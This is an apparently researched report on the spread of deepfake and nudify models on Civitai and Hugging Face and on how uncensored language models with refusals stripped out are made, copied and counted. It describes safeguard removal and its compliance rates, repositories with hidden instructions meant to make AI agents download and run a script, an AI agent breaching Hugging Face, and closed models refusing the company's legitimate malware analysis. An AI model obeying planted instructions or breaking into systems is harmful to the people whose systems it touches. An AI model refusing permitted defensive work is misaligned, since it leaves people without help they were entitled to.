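Paid requests show how hard it was for Civitai to enforce even a narrower ban. Users can post "bounties", which offer Buzz to whoever makes the model or image they want. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a model requested for innocent pictures can also make sexual ones.

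Civitai had banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but such requests persisted, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper. These could have been old requests that nobody had deleted rather than new ones that the ban failed to stop. The data end before the wider ban of May 2025, so they can't show what it achieved. The top fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake bounties, so closing a fairly small number of accounts might have had a large effect.

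Other researchers found that many kinds of harmful models remained on Civitai. *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models tailored to harmful services, counted 10,678 there, more than on any other hub it examined. It also found that many such models appeared on a less moderated archive site right after Civitai's April rules. New uploads of these models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but the ban on real people came three weeks into May, and many of the surveyed models depict nobody in particular. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched suggestive search terms, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which must also match many harmless models.

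*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models that people shared on 4chan for making sexual images, and found that 98.7% came through a single archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. People share links that work, so a model that vanished completely would never have entered the sample. The 63% therefore can't be used as the survival rate for all deleted models.

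*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of models and related resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which it treats as possible displacement from Civitai. But the rise began two months after Civitai's ban, and Tensor.Art, another large site, restricted the same kind of model in July, so some of the newcomers may have come from there.

### Damage to the trade

Both readings of the ban are partly right. Civitai had offered search, sample images, ratings, payments and an audience, and Hugging Face offered none of this for files with meaningless names. A casual user who once needed only to type a celebrity's name now had to learn that the archive existed and find its index. The ban also took away the recognition that makers got from a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic describe. Few people can have made the models for tips alone, since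 the Oxford researchers found that tips for all 34,439 had come to only about $1,500.

Committed users were in a better position because they had their old downloads and the archive, and could make new models at home. Maiberg expected the ban to hamper the trade "at least temporarily" but doubted that it would slow people down for long.

An archive preserves only models that already exist. People uploaded nearly 2,400 likeness models to Civitai in December 2024, and some of those probably exposed people who had never had a model made of them before. If the ban reduced the number of new models, it protected people even though every archived file stayed online. Nobody has published a count of new likeness models across all sites before and after May 2025. Such a count would be more useful than another tally of copies.

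The ban most likely made the trade smaller, harder to find and more dependent on enthusiasts. The evidence that it shrank is indirect and rests mainly on the copies being much less convenient.

### Shame and money

Publicity alone had changed Civitai's policies only slightly. After years of critical coverage, the site had filtered its own generator and banned some paid requests, but it still hosted models of real people. It banned those models in the same week it lost card payments.

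Shame may still have played a part through the payment companies, which have reputations to protect even when the sites they serve care little about theirs. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) reports that a deepfake site's Stripe account disappeared shortly after the investigative outlet asked Stripe about the site. Whether similar pressure affected Civitai's processor is unknown. Civitai did not name the company, and attributed the decision to a general policy on AI sites with adult content.

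Payment pressure can also reach the sites that users move to. Many Civitai users had taken their models to Tensor.Art, which had a tool for importing them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Tensor.Art switched off the tool and restricted pornography and content depicting real celebrities, citing demands from card organisations and regulators.

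But payment companies and the public have different concerns. Civitai's April rules covered hypnosis and pictures of guns pointed at people, which have little to do with the women in the Oxford data. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on the games site Itch.io and quotes a complaint that this pressure damages the arts. A processor can force a site to change within days, but it isn't accountable to the victims or the users, and its demands may lead the site to remove lawful work along with the abuse.

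Pressure from payment companies also doesn't work on people who aren't selling anything, such as the Discord volunteers, who gave the models away under pseudonyms. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer reported a payment company making any demand of Hugging Face in July 2025. The journalists' leverage was Hugging Face's reputation as an ethical firm, and at first the company removed only some of the files on their list.

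## Public pressure on Hugging Face, 2025 to 2026

The volunteers who copied Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face used pseudonyms, so public scandal may not affect them. It might still affect Hugging Face, which has investors, business customers and a reputation for ethics to protect. In 2024 its senior leaders wrote in Teen Vogue that nonconsensual deepfake pornography was a "massively harmful practice", according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

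Hugging Face had removed individual models of real people well before the copies from Civitai arrived, though not consistently. During Joe Biden's presidency it took down several models that made Xi Jinping appear to sing, weeks after it confirmed that China had blocked its site. A co-founder who removed one of them cited the company's rule against impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that models that did essentially the same thing with Biden's voice stayed up.

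### Warnings from Australia

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces codes that require the whole online industry to act against the worst material, including sexual abuse images of children. It found that Australians had used models downloaded from hubs such as Hugging Face to make such images, some showing real children and survivors of abuse. eSafety raised this with Hugging Face and announced in late November 2025 that the company had changed its terms of service.

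Hugging Face's terms now require everyone with an account to take steps to reduce the risk that people will use the models they upload to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce these terms whenever it learns of a breach, whether from a user's report or its own safety work. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million (roughly US$33 million). That is about a third of the US$100 million a year that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in June 2026 the company was on course to earn.

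This partly solves the problem of pseudonymous uploaders, because a regulator can fine Hugging Face even if it never finds the uploader. eSafety compares hubs to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". However, the company's duty to enforce begins only when it learns of a breach, so it can reduce what it has to enforce by looking for fewer breaches. The new terms also cover only children and terrorism, whereas most of the likeness models from Civitai depicted adult women. Hugging Face's general content policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but those models had stayed up.

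eSafety had a more tangible result with a hosted service. A British company that ran three popular "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, was receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. It blocked Australian users after an official warning in September. Australians who had already downloaded a model from Hugging Face lost nothing when the terms changed.

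### Partial removals

By June 2026 Hugging Face had removed some of the models that journalists reported in 2025, including the one based on a teenage-looking actress. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still had accounts, though the company had deleted some or all of their files. Transformer also found a user with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around US politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Delangue was in Washington that month to talk to policymakers about open-source AI. Hugging Face did not respond to Transformer before publication.

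Some uploaders seem to have adapted to the attention. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, who studies such models, told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens on the site still named real people, but that their sample pictures were suggestive rather than explicit. He thought the uploaders had probably realised that nudity might alert the company's safety staff. The people who re-uploaded the 5,000 Civitai models that 404 Media traced had given them names that identified nobody. If moderators mostly remove openly labelled models, the discreetly labelled ones will remain, and they may work just as well.

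### The AI Forensics audit

The reports of 2025 were about files that people download. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics turned to Hugging Face's 1.5 million "Spaces", demos that let visitors run a model in a web browser, usually for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests, which checked whether popular demos had safeguards, whether the models behind them would undress someone, and whether people were asking them to.

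For the first test, the team collected the most-liked demos in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 in each. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of every demo that produced images or video and look for checks on user inputs or on outputs. Only 3% checked outputs, and none checked inputs. The number of demos was nearly 500, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so 3% is about 15. Most of these used a checker that comes free with Stable Diffusion and blocks explicit pictures. The language model may have misread some of the code, and it would have missed any filter inside the image model or on an outside server.

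The second test partly fills that gap. The researchers took the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing demos and gave each the same plain request to undress a woman in a picture. The woman was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone, and the researchers used no tricks to get round refusals. Seven of the nine models complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) says that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Nine models and one request are too few to estimate a compliance rate for the whole site, but these models powered some of its most prominent demos, most of which were advertised as general image editors.

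For the third test, AI Forensics put up its own image-editing demos, which always returned an error message instead of a picture. It did not present them as sexual. Over a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4, an AI model, sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The published percentages are calculated from different totals, so approximate counts are easier to compare.

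| Requests to the decoy demos | Published share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all | 39 |

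Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because demos that advertised nudity would have attracted more such requests. That is true of those demos, but the figure could still be too high for ordinary image editors. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and the team removed only duplicates. To protect privacy, the team logged nothing that could identify a user, so it can't tell whether 655 people made those requests or a few dozen people made them repeatedly. People who just want to remove a background may also prefer a well-known demo to a new one with no reputation. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the people pictured were real. The test does show that within a week, with no advertising, hundreds of such requests reached demos that looked like ordinary image editors.

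An image editor, unlike the models that Civitai banned, needs no training on a particular person's face. It works on any photograph, including one of a classmate or a neighbour. Few of the requests in the table involve public figures, so a hub could delete every celebrity LoRA and leave almost all of the requests unaffected.

### Responses to the audit

AI Forensics gave Hugging Face its findings before publishing them on 28 July. WIRED also contacted the company, and some pages promoting nudify services then disappeared, though WIRED could not establish that its questions were the reason. The next day Stan argued that the European Union's planned ban on nudify apps would miss tools like these, which are upstream of any app. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to Euronews' *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). *Hugging Face confronté au problème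 des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police service for reporting illegal content online, Pharos.

The letter from Congress followed on 30 July. Senator Margaret Hassan, the committee's ranking member, signed it alone, so it was a request for information, not a demand from the whole committee. She asked how Hugging Face reviewed demos before they went public, how many it had identified as able to make such images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify the company. She set a deadline of 20 August. No answer seems to have become public by early December 2026, though the company may have replied privately.

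The letter records part of Hugging Face's position. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, had told WIRED that the company could "easily" filter what goes into and comes out of a system.

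Both may be partly right. A single filter that worked inside all 1.5 million demos would be hard to build, because each demo is a program that its developer can write in almost any way. But the company can find out what a demo can do without reading every request. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that on 5 August the group built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce nonconsensual nudes, and used it to find demos on Hugging Face that could. The company could run such a test and require an output check on every demo that failed. Judging by the nine models in the audit, a large share of image editors would fail, so Hugging Face would have to impose a rule on many ordinary developers as well as remove a few bad ones. By early December there was no public sign that it had done so.

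### Demos and downloaded files

Hugging Face has much more control over demos than over model files. A demo that runs on its computers is, in effect, a hosted product, which the company can filter or switch off for everyone at once. If the company deletes a model file, people who have already downloaded it can still use their copies.

Switching off a demo would not stop a determined user either, since the model behind it usually remains available for download. But running an image model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience, while a demo needs only a photograph and a sentence. Many of the people who sent requests to the decoys may have had neither the hardware nor the skill. Without the demos, some would go to a commercial nudify site, though nobody has measured how many. Still, pressure on a hub has the best chance of reducing abuse when it targets demos, because the company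 can switch them off completely and their users are probably the least committed.

Users who complained about GPT-4chan in 2022 thought its files were more dangerous than its demo. With nudify tools, the demo may be more dangerous, because one fake picture can be enough to humiliate or blackmail someone.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face has good reasons not to remove every model that someone could misuse. One is that defenders often need to ask the same questions as attackers, so a model that refuses to answer them leaves defenders worse off. Hugging Face experienced this in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that when the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware. The company switched to GLM, an open-weight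 model.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model that has lost its safeguards was not necessarily designed for any of those things. This makes it difficult to decide which models to prohibit. In early October the company removed one model that its uploader had openly marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models by the same uploader, one of them behind a page of conditions that users must accept, as well as models that other people had advertised for the same purpose. The company did not explain why it treated them differently.

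Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that freely distributing models without safeguards to everyone creates obvious risks. The same argument about casual users applies to demos, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, because someone who can use a hacking model well can probably find a copy elsewhere.

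Research and free expression are much better reasons for keeping model files available than for offering unfiltered demos. A researcher studying how image models behave can download one and run it privately, or ask for access to a restricted demo. Bouchaud and Semenzin ask Hugging Face to moderate the tools. They don't accuse it of creating them, or object to AI-generated erotica as such. A filter for explicit images would also block consensual erotica and probably some art and medical pictures. But about 292 of the 1,081 requests to the decoys were not sexual, and a filter that checks outputs would allow nearly all requests like those.

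### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026, five weeks after the audit, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Investors had valued the company at about $4.5 billion, just over a third of that price, when Transformer reported on its deepfake models in July 2025. Scandal might have lowered the sale price, but it did not make Hugging Face hard to sell.

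Nvidia has an interest in keeping Hugging Face large and busy. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are developing their own chips, and that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a future source of revenue. Nusca also notes that Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia the year before to stay independent. Huang promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The announcement mentions safety only in a list of things that Nvidia's engineering could help improve, and it contains no commitment on moderation.

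The sale could make the hub easier or harder to influence. Nvidia can afford the staff and computing power to test demos on a large scale, so Hugging Face would find it harder to claim that it lacks the means. Politicians and regulators also deal far more with Nvidia than with a ten-year-old start-up. But few of Nvidia's customers will stop buying chips because of something uploaded to Hugging Face. The maximum Australian penalty, a third of Hugging Face's yearly revenue, is about 0.25 per cent of what Nvidia agreed to pay for the company. Unless governments threaten heavier penalties, much will depend on whether Nvidia regards moderation as part of running a business that 200,000 companies use, or as a threat to the openness it has just paid for.

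## How uncensored language models are made, copied and kept available

The campaign against Hugging Face was mostly about tools that make images, but the site also hosts thousands of uncensored language models. Their makers have changed the weights to remove most of the refusals that the original developer trained in.

Security researchers have good reasons to want uncensored models, and so do others. According to Michigan Public, police could use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Whether public pressure could make these models rarer depends on how many people would have to act and on what remains available after a model's web page is gone. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the security research company 10a Labs, is the most detailed account of how they are supplied. It follows the models from official release to finished application between January 2024 and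 early March 2026.

### How 10a Labs counted

The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese. It also listed everything published by 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 repositories, the project pages that Hugging Face counts as models or datasets. The company then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read the details of each one and sort it into a category. This step removed 30% as false alarms and left 12,360, made up of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

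No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The search could find only models whose uploaders gave some hint of what they were. It would probably have missed a language model with a meaningless name, like those of the Civitai copies. Two repositories can also hold identical weights, so the 3,471 pages may contain fewer than 3,471 different models.

### Originals and copies

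An original uncensored model usually has to be compressed, or quantised, before it spreads to home computers. The compressed copy works without the original file and behaves much like it. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) put 55 harmful requests to 12 compressed uncensored models and to their originals. The copies answered 68% of the requests and the originals 72%.

Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the copies are unevenly distributed. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. The remaining originals average just under two copies, and some must have none. Deleting an original with no copies could still remove the model's only public source.

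Original uncensored models and their copies mostly come from different accounts. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced originals and 1,011 that published copies, and reports that only 24% of producers also redistribute. Elsewhere it describes the 24% as the overlap between the two groups, which would mean a somewhat larger number of accounts, but still a minority of producers.

Production of uncensored models is spread widely, with about 61% of producers publishing only one. Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies (2,905, 936 and 364). The owner of the smallest of the three claims to belong to the same team as the largest, so they may represent only two independent groups.

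The largest account has automated part of the work and takes requests from the public, in about 3,000 discussions so far. 10a Labs saw no sign that copiers coordinate with producers. Copiers take whatever is public, so a hobbyist's single upload can spread even if the hobbyist never returns to the site.

### What a deletion removes

If Hugging Face deleted all 192 originals by the producer whose models are copied most, about 1,800 compressed copies would remain on other people's pages. Someone who only wanted to chat with one of the models might not notice the change. To remove the models from its site, Hugging Face would have to find and delete those copies too.

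Deleting originals would still do some good. Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that further changes work much less well on a compressed copy, so people who want to build on an uncensored model need the full-size file. Sokhansanj also found that compressed versions received only about 10% of downloads, which would make the originals more important than 10a Labs suggests, but that share is probably too low. The largest copying account alone had 21.5% of the downloads in the same data, so sorting files by their labels must have missed many compressed ones.

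In the best-known disappearance, the account with 936 copies, 11% of the total, vanished from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. 10a Labs treats this as evidence that models outlive a takedown and asserts that the copies persist elsewhere, but it does not say how many. It also does not say who removed the account or why, so the owner may have left voluntarily.

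Most of those 936 copies were made from other people's models, whose pages did not depend on the vanished account. Anyone with suitable hardware can compress a model again as long as the full-size original is available. Users who need a ready-made copy can find one only if someone else compressed the same model. Nobody has published how many of the 936 had a second compressed copy, a number that would show how much the disappearance mattered to these users.

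Copying between hubs is better documented. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting sites for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face, and located 3,826 of them, or 33%. Two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope, had 2,473 and 1,670 respectively, and some models appeared on more than one site. The search matched uploaders' names and model names, so it would have missed renamed copies. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenCSG promised to improve its service, which suggests that exposure can get a response from smaller hubs as well. It is not known whether the models were then taken down.

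A file removed from one hub can remain available on another, as a recent malware case shows. In November 2026 security researchers reported five Hugging Face repositories with harmful files, several of them advertised as uncensored models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the others carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face disabled all five. On 29 November, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available from Ollama, a program for running models at home with its own download library. The file's digital fingerprint matched exactly, and the page showed 173 downloads. The two libraries have different owners, and deleting a file from one does not delete it from the other. Disagreement about openness can't explain why this copy stayed up, since hardly anyone defends the right to distribute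 a trojan.

### Automation and the choice of parent model

Sokhansanj noticed in the summer of 2025 that the growth of uncensored models was slowing, and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable new models to modify. In November, a free tool automated the removal of refusals. Michigan Public reported that work that had needed a specialist now took as little as a few minutes. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, while the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

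The tool does not account for the whole increase. 10a Labs found signs of it in about 54% of new originals in early 2026. That leaves around 155 of the 338 a month with no sign of the tool, which is still well above the old rate of 89. Some of the 155 may be unlabelled products of the same tool, since 21% of all originals carry no indication of how they were made. The comparison may also exaggerate the growth, because it relies on the publication dates of repositories that still existed when the company searched, and older ones had had more time to disappear.

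Automation also seems to have led people to publish more models. Of the accounts that used the tool, 49% published only one model with it, compared with 69% to 75% of those that used fine-tuning.

Producers can switch between official releases. Models based on Chinese releases made up 1% of new uncensored repositories at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed close to half. Most of these Chinese-based models derive from Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's wide availability, since some leading producers still work mainly with Western models. If public pressure had persuaded Meta to stop releasing Llama, producers would probably have moved to Qwen even sooner.

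A developer's choices before release may still matter. Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of uncensored repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though the company kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that the way Microsoft trained the models may make their safeguards harder to remove. The study did not test this explanation, and the models may simply have become less popular.

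The people involved have begun to expect takedowns. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of uncensored models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how easily people could get them. The tool's developer told Michigan Public about work to keep the tool usable if Hugging Face and similar sites remove the models. The developer openly argues that powerful people would have unrestricted models in any case and that everyone else should have them too, so shame is unlikely to be a deterrent.

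### How often the models comply

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five official releases with 50 requests each, on subjects including fraud, disinformation and discrimination. GPT-5 was used to rate whether each answer complied at least in part. Sokhansanj also rated 300 of the answers by hand, and the two sets of ratings matched 99.7% of the time. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the official releases with 19.2%.

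The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published a month earlier, gives 74.1% and 18.8% for the same 25 models. It used a different AI judge, which agreed with Sokhansanj's own verdicts on only 89% of the sample in a later check. The figures therefore probably changed mainly because the judging became more accurate.

The figure for official releases depends heavily on one of DeepSeek's models, which complied with 39% of the requests. The other four complied with about 14% on average. The selection of modified models favoured large and recent ones, so 80.0% is not an estimate for all the uncensored models on the hub. Many readers would also consider some of the requests harmless, such as one for a poem praising the independence of Tibet or Taiwan, which Sokhansanj included to test compliance with Chinese rules.

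Other tests gave similar results. Lin and colleagues used different requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliant. By that measure, uncensored models complied 69% of the time and models with safeguards 23%. In a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), modified open-weight models had almost no guardrails left.

Removing a chatbot's refusals can leave the rest of its manner unchanged. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told Michigan Public that some uncensored models cheerfully praise plans to build a bomb. Hunter worries about the effect on people who have nobody else to talk to.

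### Why the totals differ

Transformer counted more than 6,500 uncensored models on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. This is the most recent of several totals in circulation.

| Source | Date of count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including official releases that never had any |
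| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | Models matching certain keywords, with originals and copies together |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models modified by one particular method |
| 何 | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models carrying any of three labels |

These figures differ mostly because they use different definitions, so the supply only seems to shrink, grow and then halve within a year when they are put in date order. Lin and colleagues included models going back to 2022 and a popular official release from the French company Mistral that had no safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models whose makers had no interest in removing refusals. The two most recent counts cover only particular methods or labels.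 Michigan Public compared the same type of model over time when it reported growth from about 600 models in 2024.

Compressed copies also inflate the larger totals, making up about three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues counted and two thirds of 10a Labs' repositories. The best available figure for how often people have removed a model's refusals is 10a Labs' 3,471, while the number of pages a hub would have to delete is closer to 12,000. Both figures are small next to the more than two million models that Hugging Face hosted by September 2025.

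### From models to applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Most of the applications get little attention. All together, they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, or an average of seven each.

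The company classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications. Lin and colleagues had earlier examined 229 such applications by hand and found most of them benign. They judged only 14, about 6%, to be built for malicious services, and all 14 were sexual role-play or storytelling applications.

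The two shares are hard to compare. The studies defined malice differently, and 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as model names, which may have turned up more hacking tools. Its 25% figure is evidence that hundreds of openly malicious projects exist, but a poor guide to what most users of uncensored models do.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This rise did not follow the growth of models. It began months before the automated tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which lets a developer add a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama's library offers it by default. The company Venice.ai commissioned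 its own Dolphin model, and hobbyists then made 73 copies of it.

Developers mostly use the few models that are easiest to install, so the thousands of others on Hugging Face may make little difference to them. Removing those few from the most convenient library might reduce use more than deleting a much larger number of obscure ones.

### The influence of a few accounts

Copying makes uncensored models hard to remove, but a small number of accounts do much of the copying. This concentration is probably real, although 10a Labs could have exaggerated it by listing everything from 15 prolific accounts. Sokhansanj used keywords alone and still found that one account held 18.5% of the repositories and the top 20 held 54%.

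If the three largest copying accounts disappeared, 4,205 compressed copies would go with them, leaving 3,959 copies and the 3,471 originals on Hugging Face. The effect on future models could be greater, because new originals would stay uncompressed until somebody else compressed them. By comparison, 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals, so Hugging Face would have to act against many more than three producers to remove half the originals.

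But other people could take over the copying. Sokhansanj describes an account that once supplied many of the most popular compressed models and later became much less active, yet the number of uncensored models kept growing. Making compressed copies takes little skill, and Hugging Face itself offers a service that does it. Banning a few accounts would probably slow the supply for a while, and Hugging Face would have to repeat the ban as new copiers appeared.

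Banning whole accounts would also remove a lot of harmless work. The third-largest copier has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored copies. Another 218 copies come from a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers. Hugging Face could avoid most of this damage by telling such accounts to stop copying uncensored models and banning only those that refused.

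Like the Civitai volunteers, the copiers are probably easier to influence through their platform, Hugging Face, which gives them free storage and an audience. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face removes uncensored models only after users report them. A rule for the largest copying accounts would cover much of the supply at once, which would be faster than relying on thousands of separate reports.

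## Are uncensored versions used more than the official releases?

Official releases are well ahead of uncensored versions in downloads and tokens processed, and they probably have far more users too. The main exception is one uncensored version of Qwen3.6, a family of language models that Alibaba released in April 2026. At one point, this version had more than twice as many downloads as a popular ordinary compressed copy of the same model. Uncensored versions are far ahead in number of files. Qwen's official Qwen3.6 collection contains four entries, while a single Hugging Face collection of uncensored Qwen3.6 models for Apple computers contains 16.

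### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A model's page usually holds many files, so Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for one of them, normally a small file describing the model's design. Under the rules in its *Models Download Stats*, as they stood in October 2024, the count includes requests that only ask for information about the file. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore raise the download count every time it starts, without downloading anything.

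Repeat requests for a model also count as downloads. For datasets, Hugging Face treats everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models include no such step. A company that starts a model afresh on 500 servers every morning could add 15,000 downloads a month.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for the compressed copies that people run at home. Most of these pack the whole model into one file, and an uploader may offer ten sizes on the same page. Each file counts separately, so someone who downloads all ten adds ten downloads, though the company says most users take only one.

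Servers probably inflate the download counts of official releases most, while multiple files inflate the counts of compressed copies, including uncensored ones. Home users can run a model they have already downloaded every day without adding to the count.

Hugging Face lists each model's downloads over 30 days and also provides an all-time count. However, a user who recorded the all-time count daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it sometimes fell, which a running total should never do.

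### Downloads of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

The table compares three models. For Qwen3.6, the official figure covers both the standard release and Alibaba's own compressed version. The ordinary copies are by Unsloth, a company that specialises in compressing models. Counts for those copies come from johnfredone's *Prod*, Unsloth's *NVFP4* and a Hugging Face collection. The uncensored counts come from Hugging Face listings in May and June, and from Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* in July. All dates are in 2026.

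| Model | Official release | Ordinary compressed copy | One uncensored version | Uncensored as % of official | Uncensored as % of ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.10 million (28 July) | 1.02 million (16 June) | 2.72 million (16 June) | 19% | 267% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, June | 11.02 million (28 July) | 789,000 (16 June) | 372,000 (16 June) | 3% | 47% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, July | 11.02 million (28 July) | 1.26 million (10 July) | 552,000 (26 July) | 5% | 44% |
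| Gemma 4 E2B | – | 1.09 million (31 May) | 173,000 (30 May) | – | 16% |

Only the July row has a comparison with an official release in which the dates nearly match, but Enterprise DNA doesn't specify whether its figure there covers one month or all time. If it covers all time, the true share is below 5%.

Each row also covers only one uncensored version. Hugging Face listed another uncensored version of Qwen3.6-27B with 569,000 downloads on 23 June. Adding it to the two in the table gives about 1.49 million downloads, or 14% of the official figure. This total is rough because the three counts come from different weeks. It also leaves out less popular versions, but it would take many of those to match the official figure.

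The 35B-A3B model is the exception. It has 35 billion weights but uses only about three billion of them for each token, so it runs faster on a home computer than the 27B model, which uses all of its weights. Its speed may have attracted the hobbyists who are most interested in uncensored models.

Even for this model, the 267% does not mean that most home users chose the uncensored version, because Unsloth's copy is one of many ordinary ones and people can also get the model elsewhere. Ollama listed 449,200 downloads of the official Qwen3.6 (*qwen3.6:35b*) on 24 April, about a week after its release. By mid-June, an uncensored version of the older Qwen3 had only 175,300 downloads on Ollama after at least eight months, and an uncensored Gemma 4 had 26,900. An uncensored DeepSeek-R1 had 672,800 after at least ten months. A ratio between different models would mean little, but the official release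 was clearly gaining users much faster.

### How many of the downloads were people?

The download count for the uncensored 35B-A3B varied widely during June. It was 3.06 million in one listing and 2.39 million in a later one on Hugging Face, then rose from 2.72 million on the 16th to 3.96 million on the 23rd. These counts range from 17% to 28% of the official release's count in July.

Software probably caused much of the last jump in downloads. The 30-day total rose by 1.24 million in a week. If the week that dropped out of the total was average, with about 635,000 downloads, the new week had nearly 1.9 million, about three times the usual pace. Likes rose from about 1,870 to 2,150 in the same week, or 40 a day, compared with an average of 31 a day since the model appeared. A real surge of interest would probably have raised likes more.

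The ratio of downloads to likes also suggests that servers account for many of the official downloads. Alibaba's compressed version of 35B-A3B, in a format suited to data-centre chips, had 7.65 million downloads in July but 317 likes, or one like for every 24,000 downloads. The standard release had one for every 2,700, and the uncensored version had one for every 1,800 in late June.

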